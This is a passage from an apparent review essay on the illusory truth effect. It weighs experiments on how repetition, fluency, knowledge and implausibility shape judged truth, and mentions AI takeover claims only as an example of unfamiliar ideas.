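Bahník and Vranka (2017) constructed new sets of easy and difficult names and could not reproduce the earlier link between easy pronunciation and perceived safety. The original result may have depended on the particular names used. An invented name can suggest a poison or a medicine for many reasons besides ease of pronunciation, such as its resemblance to a real word. These effects are unlikely to cancel out across a short list of names, however many people are tested.

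Perceived risk is also different from judged truth. In 2014, Newman and colleagues tested judged truth more directly by attributing trivia claims to people with foreign names that were easy or hard to pronounce. Participants accepted more of the claims attributed to people with easy names. This is some evidence that ease of pronunciation affects judged truth, but a name can also influence how trustworthy or familiar the person seems, and the problem with the food additives is a reason to repeat the study with many new names.

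Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues (2021), in *Metacognitive experiences as information*, list the familiarity of a speaker's accent among the sources of ease, citing a 2010 study by Lev-Ari and Keysar. In that study, people judged trivia statements such as "Ants don't sleep" less true when a non-native speaker read them aloud. Listeners knew the speakers were only reciting statements someone else had supplied, which was meant to rule out doubts about the speakers' knowledge. When the researchers drew attention to the difficulty of understanding an accent, listeners corrected for a mild accent but not a heavy one.

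Later results conflict. Souza and Markman (2013) found that a foreign accent had no effect on such judgments, and Stocker (2017) found none in Switzerland. Boduch-Grabka and Lev-Ari (2021) found lower belief in statements spoken with a Polish accent, and reported that the difference shrank after listeners had heard more of the accent. Difficulty understanding the accent would explain this, but greater exposure could also have made listeners more comfortable with the speakers. The effect may exist for some accents and audiences, but it isn't dependable enough to support a general rule about ease and truth.

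### Wording and grammar

Claims also differ in how easy their sentences are to follow. Hansen and Wänke reported in 2010 that people judge concretely worded statements truer than abstract ones. Their participants rated a sentence saying that Dickens "wrote" a certain play truer than one saying that the play "is by" Dickens, though both are false. The effect size was 0.48, but with only 46 participants the 95% interval ran from 0.19 to 0.78.

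Henderson, Vallée-Tourangeau and Simons (2019), in *The Effect of Concrete Wording on Truth Judgements*, repeated the experiment as a Registered Report, using translations of the original materials. They found an effect of 0.08 among the 246 people analyzed who completed it on paper in Britain and the United States, and 0.11 among the 220 who completed it online. Both intervals included zero. An effect this small could still exist, but one near the original estimate is very unlikely.

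More complicated grammar has a similarly weak influence on judged truth. Schmidt and Heck (2024), in *The relevance of syntactic complexity for truth judgments*, tested simple and complex versions of trivia statements in three online experiments. In the first two, participants took longer to read the complex versions but did not rate them less true. Repetition raised truth ratings in the same experiments, so something other than the facts could influence participants' judgments.

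Grammar may have had no effect earlier because participants noticed the awkward wording, blamed it for the difficulty and so ignored the difficulty when judging truth. Schmidt and Heck tested this explanation in the third experiment by varying how noticeable the complexity was. They also improved the statements and made the two versions equal in length. This time participants judged simple statements true slightly more often, but it made no difference how noticeable the complexity was. The results support a small effect of grammar, but not the proposed explanation for why it was missing earlier.

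### Claims in unfamiliar technical vocabulary

The claim that advanced AI systems would pursue "instrumentally convergent" goals is hard to process for a listener who doesn't know the term. The term refers to goals, such as acquiring money or computing power, that help with almost any other aim. If difficult vocabulary works like faint print or complex grammar, it should make the claim seem slightly less true, or make no difference.

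That prediction is an extrapolation. The experiments on grammar come closest to testing it, but their participants could work out a complex sentence by rereading it. Rereading doesn't reveal the meaning of an unknown technical term, so people may never understand the claim. Jargon can also suggest that the speaker is an expert, which could raise judged truth and hide any drop caused by the difficulty.

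The size of the effect is just as uncertain, since most of these experiments used trivia rather than claims that people find absurd. If plain wording helped a technical claim only as much as clear print helped the statements in Vogel and colleagues' experiments, a listener who had rated the claim close to "definitely false" would still reject it. These results therefore give little reason to think that hard words alone would make people dismiss an otherwise believable claim on first hearing. A plain-language version would also leave the idea itself just as unfamiliar.

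## Why ease is read as truth

Repetition does more to make a statement seem true than clear print or simple grammar does, so ease may explain only part of repetition's effect. Psychologists have proposed three main explanations, which make different predictions but could all be partly right.

| Explanation | What repetition changes | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition and source memory | People remember, or think they remember, meeting the statement | Believing that a statement is repeated raises its judged truth, and remembering an unreliable source lowers it |
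| Learned link between ease and truth | The statement becomes easier to process, and experience has taught people that easy statements are usually true | Anything that adds ease raises judged truth, and new training can reverse the effect |
| Referential theory | The statement's concepts become linked in memory | Statements that fit the links gain, even if people have never seen them, and statements that conflict with the links lose |

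### Memory for the statement and its source

People may reason that a statement they have met before is probably true. *Truth by Repetition … without repetition* (Mattavelli, Corneille and Unkelbach, 2021) describes a 1979 study, published under the pen name Bacon, in which participants gave higher truth ratings to statements they believed they had seen before, including some that were new. But recognition can't be the whole explanation. *A general model of fluency effects in judgment and decision making* (Unkelbach and Greifeneder) cites a 1992 study by Begg, Anas and Farinacci in which repeated statements seemed truer even when participants couldn't remember seeing them.

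Begg and colleagues also paired some statements with a credible source and others with a source that participants knew to be unreliable. Even statements from the unreliable source gained judged truth. To explain this, the researchers separated the influence of recollecting the source from the influence of familiarity. Let R be the chance that a participant recollects the source, and F the chance that familiarity leads to the answer "true" when they don't. If the two influences are independent, the chance of answering "true" is:

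credible source: R + F(1 − R)

unreliable source: F(1 − R)

Participants answer "true" to a statement from a credible source if they recollect the source or if the statement feels familiar. When the source is unreliable, they answer "true" only if the statement feels familiar and they fail to recollect the source.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that F is 0.625 and that participants call 45% of new statements true. If they recollect the source 20% of the time, they call 50% of the unreliable source's statements true, so repetition has increased belief in those statements. If they recollect it 60% of the time, they call only 25% true, so repetition has reduced belief in them.

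Differences in recollection could therefore reconcile Begg and colleagues' result with the later evidence. Ye and colleagues found an average effect of −0.73 (interval −0.95 to −0.50) across 16 effects from experiments that marked a source as unreliable, so repeated statements seemed less true than new ones. Garcia-Marques, Silva and Mello (2016) note in *Judging the Truth-Value of a Statement In and Out of a Deep Processing Context* that when Begg and colleagues divided participants' attention during exposure, recollection weakened and the effect of repetition grew, as the formula predicts.

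Source memory can explain why people sometimes resist a familiar statement, but not why familiarity inclines them to judge it true.

### A learned link between ease and truth

People could in principle take ease as a sign of almost anything. Unkelbach and Greifeneder describe a 1987 experiment by Mandler, Nakamura and Van Zandt, in which participants saw pairs of grey shapes, one old and one new. Participants tended to choose the old shape whether they were asked which they liked better, which was brighter or which was darker. They seem to have noticed that one shape was easier to process and used that difference to answer whatever question they were asked.

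Unkelbach and Greifeneder propose that easy statements seem true rather than false because people learn the connection from feedback. If the statements a person finds easy usually turn out to be correct, the person comes to treat ease as a sign of truth. If those statements usually turned out to be false, the person should learn the opposite.

Unkelbach tested this in 2007. In one experiment, participants learned from feedback that statements in easily legible colours were usually false, and afterwards judged easily legible statements false. But they could have learned a rule about colours without using ease at all. A further experiment dealt with this objection in three steps:

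1. Participants read a set of statements.
2. They judged the truth of statements in high or low colour contrast and learned after each judgment whether they had been right. For one group, high contrast went with truth. For the other, low contrast did.
3. They judged statements printed in black on white. Half came from the first step and half were new, and old statements were no more likely to be true than new ones.

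In the last step, all the statements looked alike, so participants could not use colour to judge them. Even so, the group that had learned to associate high contrast with truth called more old statements true, which is the usual effect. The group that had learned the opposite called more new statements true. Participants had apparently learned to treat ease in general as a sign of truth or falsehood, and applied this to the ease that comes from repetition.

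The training experiment by Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello gave a conflicting result: participants who had learned to distrust clear print still judged repeated statements truer. Unkelbach and Greifeneder cite a 2012 study by Olds and Westerman as a replication of the reversal, but that study concerned recognition memory. It is therefore uncertain how reliably training with print changes the effect of repetition. Even a reliable reversal would show only that people can learn a new link between ease and truth during an experiment, not that they learned the ordinary one the same way.

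People can also hold explicit beliefs about what ease means. In a 2001 experiment, Winkielman and Schwarz asked participants to recall either 4 childhood events (easy) or 12 (hard). They told some participants that happy memories fade quickly and others that unhappy memories do. The first group rated their childhood as happier when recall was hard, because they could attribute the difficulty to having had a happy childhood. The second group rated theirs as less happy when recall was hard.

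In this case the participants felt the same difficulty but drew different conclusions from it. Unkelbach and Greifeneder think feedback works more directly, so a person may be unable to state the rule they have learned. They see the two processes as complementary.

### Links between concepts in memory

Unkelbach and Rom proposed the referential theory in 2017, partly because repetition has a larger effect on judged truth than ease alone. A person reading that the zipper was invented in Norway probably knows about zippers and about Norway but has never connected them until the sentence links them. When the sentence appears again, the person judges it true because its parts now fit together in memory. The link also makes the sentence easier to process, more familiar and easier to recognise. Clear print makes reading easier but creates no link, so it should have less effect.

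According to the theory, a statement can also seem true on first reading if the reader's memory already connects its concepts in a way that fits the statement. Even a repeated statement can seem false if those connections conflict with it.

According to Ye and colleagues, Udry and Barber also argue that the meaning must stay consistent. Reading that the zipper was invented in Norway should not make the claim that Norway once banned the zipper seem truer, although both sentences use the same concepts.

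Experiments with questions give the theory some support. Mattavelli, Bianchi and Motterlini (2025) showed participants some sentences as statements and others as questions. In a first experiment with 100 participants, repetition had no significant effect on the judged truth of sentences that were questions in both the exposure and judgment phases. A second experiment, with 325 participants, included a group who saw questions only in the exposure phase. For this group, repetition raised judged truth, but much less than when the sentences were statements in both phases.

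A question mentions the same concepts as the matching statement in nearly the same words, so it should provide much of the same ease. But a question doesn't assert that the concepts belong together. Participants may also take an assertion, unlike a question, as a sign that someone believes it, so the result doesn't support only the referential theory.

Careful thought also changes the influence of repetition and contrast in different ways. Garcia-Marques and colleagues asked some participants for their first intuition about each statement and others to judge carefully. Some in each group had to remember a string of letters while doing so. In the first experiment, with 113 undergraduates, repetition raised ratings by an average of 1.45 points on a seven-point scale. The rise was still 1.03 points among participants who judged carefully and had no letters to remember.

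In a second experiment, Garcia-Marques and colleagues varied contrast instead of repetition. When participants had the time and motivation to think, the effect of contrast reversed completely. They seem to have overcorrected for clear print, whereas the effect of repetition persisted under the same conditions. If repetition worked only through ease, we might expect participants to correct for it too. But repetition may be harder to notice than print as a source of ease.

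### Telling people that a statement is repeated

Mattavelli and colleagues tested whether people have to see a statement twice for repetition to make it seem truer. In their first experiment, 135 online participants rated the truth of 40 trivia statements on a scale from 1 to 6. One group had already seen 20 of the statements for 2.5 seconds each. The other group had seen none, but each statement appeared under a label indicating whether other people had seen it in the first part of an experiment.

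Real repetition had an effect of 0.49. The labels had an effect of 0.05, which was not statistically significant. In a second experiment, with 333 participants, the effects were 0.38 for real repetition and 0.26 for labels, both significant. A third group had real repetition and labels together, and their effect of 0.43 was not reliably larger than that of repetition alone. Combining the two experiments, Mattavelli and colleagues estimated an effect of 0.42 for real repetition and 0.18 for labels.

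The labels did not make the statements easier to process, so their effect seems to come from reasoning that repeated statements are more likely to be true. But the instructions may have exaggerated this effect. Participants in the label group were told to answer as if they had taken part in the exposure phase, and some may have answered according to how they thought repetition affects people. The estimate of 0.18 is therefore weak evidence of how much of the ordinary effect comes from deliberate reasoning.

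After rating the statements, participants said which were old and which were new. In most groups, they were wrong about one time in ten. For these errors the effect reversed, and new statements mistaken for old ones seemed truer than old statements mistaken for new ones. This looks like Bacon's finding that believed repetition matters more than actual repetition. But participants had already rated the statements, so they may have assumed they had seen a statement because they had rated it true.

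### Statements that follow from what people have read

If repetition raises judged truth only by making a sentence familiar, it should have no effect on sentences that people have never seen. In *Does mere exposure to ideas encourage belief in them?*, Mikell and Powell (2022) tested this with 24 false premises. Half implied that another false statement was true. For example, "The Tour de France has been held every year since its inception in 1903" implies that the race took place during both world wars. The others implied that a true statement was false. One was that no American astronauts had died since the *Challenger* explosion in 1986, which implies that the space shuttle *Columbia* did not break up in 2003.

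In the main part of the first experiment, participants took a true-or-false quiz that included eight of the premises. They later rated statements that followed from these premises and others that followed from premises they hadn't seen. In a second experiment, 286 participants rated how interesting the statements were instead of taking the quiz, which made them less likely to give matching answers later just to be consistent.

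Mikell and Powell used a statistical model to separate the influence of the topic's familiarity from that of the premise's content. Familiarity should raise ratings of every related statement, while the content should raise some ratings and lower others. The estimates below are in the model's units, not points on the rating scale.

| Influence | Experiment 1, quiz | Experiment 2, interest ratings |
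|---|---|---|
| Content of the premise | 0.17 (0.00 to 0.35) | 0.38 (0.21 to 0.55) |
| Familiarity of the topic | 0.07 (−0.09 to 0.23) | 0.13 (−0.03 to 0.29) |

The evidence for an effect of content is borderline in the first experiment but clear in the second. Among participants in the first experiment who were told that the premises were facts, the effect was 0.53. Only encountering the premises in a quiz produced an effect about a third as large.

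Familiarity with the topic can't explain why participants judged true statements to be less true after reading something that contradicted those statements. A defender of the ease account could reply that a sentence is harder to process when it contradicts something the reader has recently read. But then ease would depend on how the two sentences fit together, which is close to what the referential theory claims.

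Participants may also have remembered a premise but forgotten that it came from an experiment, or half-believed it as soon as they read it. Mikell and Powell can't rule out that some participants thought they were supposed to reason from the premises. In *Illusory implications*, Mikell and Powell (2025) found further evidence of the effect in three preregistered experiments. Zhou and Ding (2025), in *Repetition increases the perceived truth of inferred statements*, likewise report that repeating statements makes what people can infer from them seem more true.

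### Evidence and response bias

Someone may call a repeated statement true because its content seems better supported, or because they lean towards "true" before weighing the content. Stump, Schumacher and colleagues used a diffusion model to separate these possibilities in *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect* (2026). The model treats a decision as a point that moves randomly between a "true" boundary and a "false" one, and the person answers when the point reaches either.

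Response bias is a starting point closer to one boundary. The drift rate is the average speed at which the point moves towards "true" as the person takes in evidence. The model also includes non-decision time, which covers reading the words and pressing the key. If the boundaries are a distance a apart, the starting point is a distance z from "false", the drift rate is v and the random noise has a standard size of 1, then

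P("true") = (1 − e^(−2vz)) / (1 − e^(−2va))

With no drift, the probability is z/a. If a is 1, a person who starts at 0.6 with no drift answers "true" 60% of the time. A person who starts in the middle, at 0.5, with a drift rate of 0.4 also answers "true" 60% of the time. In the simple model, the first person is faster on average when answering "true" than when answering "false", while the second is equally fast for both answers. Researchers therefore need response times as well as answers to tell the two apart.

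In the first experiment by Stump and colleagues, 75 participants judged statements after ten minutes and after a week. Repetition shortened non-decision time, increased the drift rate and produced a bias towards "true". All three effects were weaker after a week.

In the second experiment, 81 participants read a repeated or new question and then judged a one-word answer to it. They read repeated questions faster. When the researchers modelled only the time spent judging the answer, repetition still produced a bias towards "true" but no longer changed the drift rate. The effect on drift returned when the researchers included reading time. Stump and colleagues suggest that people may begin gathering evidence while still reading the question.

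If people gather evidence while reading the question, the model would count that evidence as bias, because it would look like a head start by the time the answer appears. The model therefore would not cleanly separate the two. The results still suggest that faster reading is only part of the effect, and that a lean towards "true" based on memory or ease probably contributes to it.

### Ease compared with expectations

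People seldom notice how easily they read an ordinary sentence. According to the relative fluency account, ease of reading influences a judgment mainly when it differs from what the person expected or from the ease of reading the surrounding items. Whittlesea and Williams's invented words, such as HENSION, felt familiar because they were easier to read than people expected.

A 2008 experiment by Hansen and Wänke suggests that expectations change how people use a feeling of ease but not how strongly they feel it. Participants first did a series of tasks that led them to expect the next one to be easy or hard, then gave either two or eight arguments about voting over the internet. Giving two arguments in favour made them more supportive than giving eight, but only when the ease was unexpected. They reported that thinking of two arguments felt equally easy whether or not they had expected it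 to be.

The evidence that print contrast affects truth judgments is mixed, since Aktepe and Heck could not reproduce the effect of an unexpected change in contrast. Unkelbach and Greifeneder describe a 2009 study of repetition in which Dechêne and colleagues asked participants to rate either a mix of repeated and new statements or a list of only one kind. Repeated statements seemed truer only in the mixed lists. The same happened when participants rated how much they liked Japanese characters.

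Participants whose list contained only statements they had seen before presumably still found them easier to read than new statements. But all the statements on the list were about equally easy, so participants could not use ease to tell them apart.

### Whether new statements lose credibility

If judgments of truth depend on comparison, people could rate familiar statements as truer than new ones because familiarity raises the ratings of the old statements, because novelty lowers the ratings of the new ones, or both. People may therefore underrate a claim merely because it is new to them, or they may rate it fairly but overrate its familiar rivals.

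A mixed list can't settle this without a comparison list. The averages in this table are invented.

| List | New statements | Repeated statements |
|---|---|---|
| Only new or only repeated | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Mixed | 3.9 | 4.4 |

In the mixed list, the gap between repeated and new statements is 0.5. Comparison with the lists of only one kind shows that repeated statements gain 0.3 and new ones lose 0.2. Without those lists, a researcher could not tell how much each change contributed to the gap.

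Few experiments have one group judge repeated statements and another judge new ones. Ye and colleagues found only five effects from such studies, with an average of 0.17 and an interval from −0.28 to 0.61. The other 361 effects came from studies in which each person judged both kinds, and they averaged 0.38. The two averages did not differ significantly, but the interval for the five includes both zero and values well above 0.38. A reviewer in the *Peer Review File* had pressed for this comparison, citing Dechêne and colleagues' evidence that the effect is larger when lists mix repeated and new statements. There are too few studies to confirm or refute that.

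In the 2010 meta-analysis by Dechêne and colleagues, the effect was 0.11 larger when researchers compared old statements with new ones than when they compared two ratings of the same statements. This difference may arise entirely because comparing two ratings requires participants to rate truth in the exposure phase, which itself weakens the effect, rather than because new statements seem less true. Ye and colleagues found an average effect of 0.10 in studies with a truth judgment at exposure and 0.42 in studies with an unrelated task.

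Mattavelli and colleagues cite more direct evidence from Unkelbach and Stahl (2009), who used a statistical model to separate the components of the effect and found that new statements were indeed judged less true. The month-long study by Henderson and colleagues suggests otherwise. If new statements had been losing credibility beside easier ones, their ratings should have recovered as the advantage of repeated statements faded, but they hardly changed. Practice at the task could have hidden some recovery, but these ratings show no sign of a substantial loss.

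The gap seems to come mostly from higher ratings for repeated statements, although ratings for new ones may also fall slightly. Someone who hears about AI takeover for the first time may therefore be comparing it with familiar reassurances that repetition has made more convincing. But the new statements in these experiments connected ordinary things, such as zippers and Norway. Under the referential theory, a claim that conflicts with the links already in a person's memory could receive a lower rating, whether or not the person had just read easier statements.

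## Repetition against knowledge and against absurdity

Most of the experiments so far used statements that participants could not check from memory. People who firmly reject a claim usually think it contradicts something they know, and psychologists long assumed that repetition would have no effect in such cases. In their 2010 meta-analysis, Dechêne and colleagues wrote that the effect seemed to require only that people be uncertain whether the statements were true. Researchers have since tested this assumption with well-known falsehoods and absurd statements.

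### Known falsehoods

Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, repeated statements that contradicted common knowledge, such as "The Atlantic Ocean is the largest ocean on Earth". They estimated what participants knew in two ways, from how many people in an earlier sample had known the answer and from a test that participants took after the experiment. By either measure, repetition made statements seem truer even when participants should have recognised them as false. The researchers called this "knowledge neglect".

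They then compared two models of how people combine knowledge with ease. In the knowledge-first model, a person searches memory for relevant knowledge and answers correctly if they find it. Ease influences the answer only if the search fails. In the ease-first model, a person may answer "true" because the statement feels easy, and they use their knowledge only if they have not already answered on the basis of ease.

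Let K be the chance that a person retrieves the relevant knowledge, E the chance that ease leads to the answer "true", and G the chance of guessing "true" when neither knowledge nor ease decides. For a false statement, the chance of answering "true" is:

knowledge first: (1 − K) × [E + (1 − E)G]

ease first: E + (1 − E)(1 − K)G

For a true statement, both models give the same formula, 1 − (1 − K)(1 − E)(1 − G). The table uses invented values. Repetition raises E from 0.1 to 0.3, G is 0.5, and K is 0.9 for known statements and 0 for unknown ones.

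| Statement | Knowledge first, new → repeated | Ease first, new → repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 55% → 65% | 55% → 65% |
| Known to be true | 95.5% → 96.5% | 95.5% → 96.5% |
| Known to be false | 5.5% → 6.5% | 14.5% → 33.5% |

The models make different predictions only for known falsehoods. If people rely on knowledge first, repetition should barely affect how they judge these statements. If they rely on ease of processing first, repetition should affect these judgments more than judgments of statements whose truth they don't know, because it misleads people who would otherwise have answered correctly.

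In their second experiment, Fazio, Brashier and colleagues found that the ease-first model fitted the answers well and the knowledge-first model did not. They concluded that people sometimes rely on ease even when they know enough to answer correctly.

### The case for knowledge first

Shechter and Klauer (2025), in *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect*, argue that this comparison was unfair to the knowledge-first model. The original version assumed that people retrieve the relevant knowledge equally often for true and false statements. They think it is harder to retrieve for false ones. The sentence "Nocturnal desert animals sleep during the day" closely matches what a person has in memory. The same sentence ending in "night" is a poorer match, and the person also has to notice that it conflicts with the stored fact.

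The original knowledge-first model also had a technical flaw, which was that no data could separate E from G. Once the search for knowledge fails, the answers depend only on E + (1 − E)G, which is 0.6 whether E is 0.2 and G is 0.5 or E is 0.5 and G is 0.2. Shechter and Klauer merged the two quantities, added a separate term for the effect of repetition and allowed knowledge to be less effective for false statements. They fitted both models to seven existing data sets, including those from 2015, and neither was clearly better.

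They therefore ran two new experiments with a total of 324 participants. In the first, 198 people rated how interesting 60 statements were, then judged 120 statements true or false. The statements were divided equally into truths, plausible falsehoods and falsehoods that people in a pilot test had found implausible. Repetition had an effect of 0.37 on the true statements, 0.25 on the plausible falsehoods and 0.17 (interval 0.02 to 0.31) on the implausible ones.

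The knowledge-first model fitted these answers well. The ease-first model fitted poorly, even when Shechter and Klauer allowed implausible statements to have their own starting level of ease and their own gain from repetition. They made these allowances to test whether the model failed only because implausible statements are hard to process and stay hard after one repetition.

The second experiment varied how accessible the knowledge was instead of varying the statements. Each of 126 students in Germany saw a cue before every statement, and the cue was either helpful or irrelevant. For example, the helpful cue before "Helicopter is an airplane without an engine" explained that helicopters need fuel and gliders do not. Helpful cues made participants much better at telling true statements from false ones, but did not reliably change the effect of repetition.

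The knowledge-first model again fitted better than its rival, although its predictions also differed significantly from the data (p = 0.001). Both models predicted that repetition would have a larger effect on false statements than on true ones, but the effect was larger for true statements (0.50) than for false ones (0.14, not statistically significant).

These results undermine the strongest form of the 2015 conclusion, that ease of processing generally takes priority over knowledge. They do not show that knowledge protects people completely, because repetition still had a small effect on the implausible falsehoods in the first experiment. A knowledge-first model can explain this effect if people sometimes fail to retrieve a fact they know.

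A 2018 study by Unkelbach and Greifeneder also suggests that information about whether a statement is true does not remove the effect. Participants received advice on each statement from an adviser whose stated accuracy ranged from 50% to 100%. They followed the more reliable advisers more often, but repetition raised judged truth by about the same amount at every level of reliability. However, participants may not have fully believed that an adviser was always right, and advice isn't the same as their own knowledge.

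### Absurd statements

In *Prior Exposure Increases Perceived Accuracy of Fake News*, Pennycook, Cannon and Rand (2018) found that people judged fake news headlines more accurate if they had seen them before. Repetition had no such effect on entirely implausible statements such as "The Earth is a perfect square". They concluded that extreme implausibility blocks the effect, but that a statement needs only a little plausibility for repetition to make it seem more accurate.

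A rating scale can miss a small change when nearly everyone already gives the lowest answer, because someone could become slightly less certain that the Earth isn't square and still choose that answer. In an unpublished follow-up to this study, 492 participants rated similar statements on a four-point scale, and several statements averaged between 1.02 and 1.11. An average of 1.05 means that at least 95% of participants chose 1, the lowest option.

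### An equal shift at every level of plausibility

In 2019, Fazio, Rand and Pennycook proposed that repetition makes all statements seem truer by the same amount, but that the change seldom affects people's answers to absurd ones. Their model has three steps:

1. Each statement has an average level of apparent truth, and individual judgments vary around it in a normal distribution.
2. A person answers "true" if their judgment is above a fixed threshold, and "false" if it is below.
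3. Repetition moves the whole distribution upwards by the same distance for every statement.

If a proportion p of people accept a statement when it is new, the proportion who accept it after repetition is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + s)

where s is the shift in standard deviations. Φ is the same function as before, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it, turning a proportion back into a number of standard deviations.

Suppose the shift is 0.2 standard deviations. A statement that half of people accept when it is new starts at 0, on the threshold, and Φ(0.2) is 0.58, so acceptance rises from 50% to 58%. A statement that 2% accept starts 2.05 standard deviations below the threshold. The shift brings it to 1.85 below, and acceptance rises only to 3.2%. A normal distribution has many judgments near its centre and few in its tails, so the same shift moves far fewer judgments over the threshold when the statement is absurd.

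The researchers tested the model on 503 online participants, who judged 80 statements ranging from absurd to obviously true, half of them repeated. Participants accepted 52% of repeated statements and 48% of new ones. The effect was largest for statements that about 53% of participants accepted (interval 49% to 59%) and shrank towards both extremes. This fitted the model, in which repetition shifts all statements equally and the effect should therefore peak at 50%.

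Aktepe and Heck (2025) argue in *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect* that this was a weak test. They simulated data from a rival model in which repetition has its largest effect on statements of medium plausibility. When the effect of repetition was small, the 2019 method detected the departure from an equal shift in only 12% of the simulated data sets.

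Aktepe and Heck then fitted the equal-shift model and three rivals directly to the 2019 data and to an independent data set from Nadarevic and colleagues. The equal-shift model did best on both. Its estimated shift was about 0.14 standard deviations in the 2019 data and 0.32 in the other set, and 0.2 lies between them. The table shows how each shift would change acceptance.

| Accept when new | Shift of 0.14 | Shift of 0.2 | Shift of 0.32 |
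|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 56% | 58% | 63% |
| 20% | 24% | 26% | 30% |
| 2% | 2.8% | 3.2% | 4.1% |
| 0.1% | 0.16% | 0.19% | 0.28% |

The support for an equal shift is stronger in the data from Nadarevic and colleagues than in the 2019 data. Bayesian comparisons require researchers to assume, before looking at the data, how large the effect is likely to be. When Aktepe and Heck used the same assumptions for all four models instead of tailoring them to each, the 2019 data no longer clearly favoured an equal shift over a larger effect at medium plausibility, but the data from Nadarevic and colleagues still did.

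Whether the shift is equal for both statements also depends on the scale. A rise from 50% to 58% multiplies the odds of acceptance by 1.4, whereas a rise from 2% to 3.2% multiplies them by 1.6. The effect is therefore larger for the absurd statement when measured in odds, smaller in percentage points and identical in standard deviations of the assumed normal distribution. Aktepe and Heck note that experiments cannot establish exactly how apparent truth is linked to answers. The model's prediction that acceptance rises slightly at the extremes is easier to test than its claim about what happens in people's minds.

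An equal shift could also explain why repetition had a smaller effect on implausible falsehoods in Shechter and Klauer's first experiment. They compared knowledge-first models with ease-first models, and this comparison does not rule out a model in which knowledge places a statement far below the threshold and repetition then moves it slightly upwards.

### Five exposures and a finer scale

Lacassagne, Béna and Corneille (2022), in *Is Earth a Perfect Square?*, used more repetitions and a finer scale to detect a change that earlier experiments might have missed. They took the 16 least plausible statements from the 2019 experiment, including "Elephants run faster than cheetahs" and "Benjamin Franklin lived 150 years". Participants saw eight of the statements five times each and rated how interesting they were. They then rated the truth of all 16 on a scale from −50 (definitely false) to +50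 (definitely true).

Among the 232 participants in the analysis, the average rating was −43.57 for new statements and −41.21 for repeated ones. The effect size was 0.28 (interval 0.15 to 0.40), which seems fairly close to the average of 0.37 that Ye and colleagues found for a single exposure. But ratings rose by only 2.4% of the 100-point scale, compared with 8% for the mostly ordinary statements in the Truth Effect Database. The standardised effect looks larger because the ratings were tightly clustered.

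Only 53% of participants rated repeated statements higher on average than new ones. Another 19% gave both the same average rating, and 28% rated repeated statements lower.

| Group | Participants | Average for new statements | Average for repeated statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher when repeated | 122 | −43.93 | −36.33 |
| No difference | 45 | −49.70 | −49.70 |
| Lower when repeated | 65 | −38.66 | −44.48 |

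The group that showed no difference gave nearly all its ratings at the very bottom of the scale, which left little room for a difference to appear. Some participants could have become less certain and still given the same ratings. Finer scales help detect such changes only if participants use the options near the end.

Lacassagne and colleagues suggest that people whose ratings fell may treat ease as a sign of falsehood, particularly because every statement was absurd. Chance could also explain the fall. Each average came from only eight statements, so some people would have rated repeated statements lower even if repetition had no effect on them. The group's reported average fall differed significantly from zero, but this doesn't rule out chance, because Lacassagne and colleagues had selected the group for its falling ratings.

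The experiment shows that extreme implausibility doesn't always block the effect. But Lacassagne and colleagues used more repetitions and a finer scale at the same time, so the experiment can't show which change made the effect detectable.

### Conspiracy theories

Conspiracy theories are closer to the strange claims people meet in public debate than a statement like "the Earth is square" is, and some have committed supporters and opponents. Béna and colleagues found that repetition led people to judge conspiracy theories as truer, but its effect on trivia was about four times as large. Their participants also found the conspiracy theories less plausible to begin with, which could explain the difference.

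In *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?*, a Registered Report with 296 American participants, Bowes and Fazio (2026) repeated the study using 36 pairs of statements. Each pair contained a false trivia statement and a conspiracy claim that people had rated almost equally plausible. For example, they paired "A hurricane is a cyclone that occurs over land" with the claim that vaccines contain tiny mind-control devices.

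On a six-point scale, repetition raised the average rating of conspiracy claims from 2.83 to 2.91 and that of trivia from 2.80 to 2.95. The difference between these two increases was not quite statistically significant in the main analysis (p = 0.061) but was significant in a secondary analysis of individual ratings (p = 0.044). A Bayesian analysis favoured equal effects only weakly, by a factor of 1.7.

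Bowes and Fazio conclude that there is no meaningful difference. Their results make a fourfold difference less likely, but an effect half as large for conspiracy claims remains quite possible. Most of the claims weren't absurd to the participants, whose average ratings were a little below the midpoint of 3.5. The experiment is therefore better evidence about claims that people doubt than about claims they dismiss outright.

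### How much of a firm rejection novelty can explain

The experiments suggest that unfamiliarity is not the main reason people firmly reject a claim, since reducing it does not make many more of them accept the claim. With a shift of 0.2, one earlier exposure raises acceptance of a claim from 2% of people to only about 3%. Raising acceptance to 50% would require a shift of 2.05, about ten times as large.

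More repetition would increase acceptance of an absurd claim, but probably not by much. In Hassan and Barber's second experiment, 27 exposures roughly doubled the effect of repetition on trivia. If they also doubled the shift for an absurd claim, acceptance would rise from 2% to about 5%.

Novelty can matter more when opinion is more evenly divided. With the same shift of 0.2, a claim that 40% of people accept when it is new would be accepted by 48% after one repetition. Unfamiliarity is therefore a reasonable explanation for mild doubt about a claim, but a poor one when nearly everyone rejects it.

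These percentages are the share of people who answered "true", not how probable people thought a claim was. A person might raise their estimate of a claim's probability from one in a thousand to one in a hundred and still answer "false" both times. If the claim is about a catastrophe, that change could matter a great deal.

The experiments also removed only one kind of unfamiliarity, by getting participants used to a short sentence. The absurd sentences contradicted facts that participants could easily recall, such as the shape of the Earth. A claim about the future, such as AI takeover, can seem absurd without contradicting any settled fact, perhaps because the listener can't see how it could happen. Repeating the claim would not explain how, so a small effect of repetition does not show that an explanation would have an equally small effect.

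## Plausibility as the ease of building a causal explanation

People often judge whether something could happen by trying to think how it would happen. How plausible the event seems depends on whether they find a believable sequence of causes.

### Simulating an event in the mind

Kahneman and Tversky (1981), in *The Simulation Heuristic*, suggested that people answer many questions about events by running something like a simulation. To judge whether the United States will send troops to secure the Saudi oilfields within ten years, for example, a person starts from the present situation and looks for a way to reach that outcome. The easier the outcome is to reach in the simulation, the more probable they judge it to be.

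Kahneman and Tversky compared the steps in a scenario to cross-country skiing. A downhill step leads towards what is normal or expected, and an uphill step requires something unlikely. A good scenario consists mostly of downhill steps. They thought, from informal observation, that a scenario's plausibility depends much more on its least plausible step than on how many steps it has.

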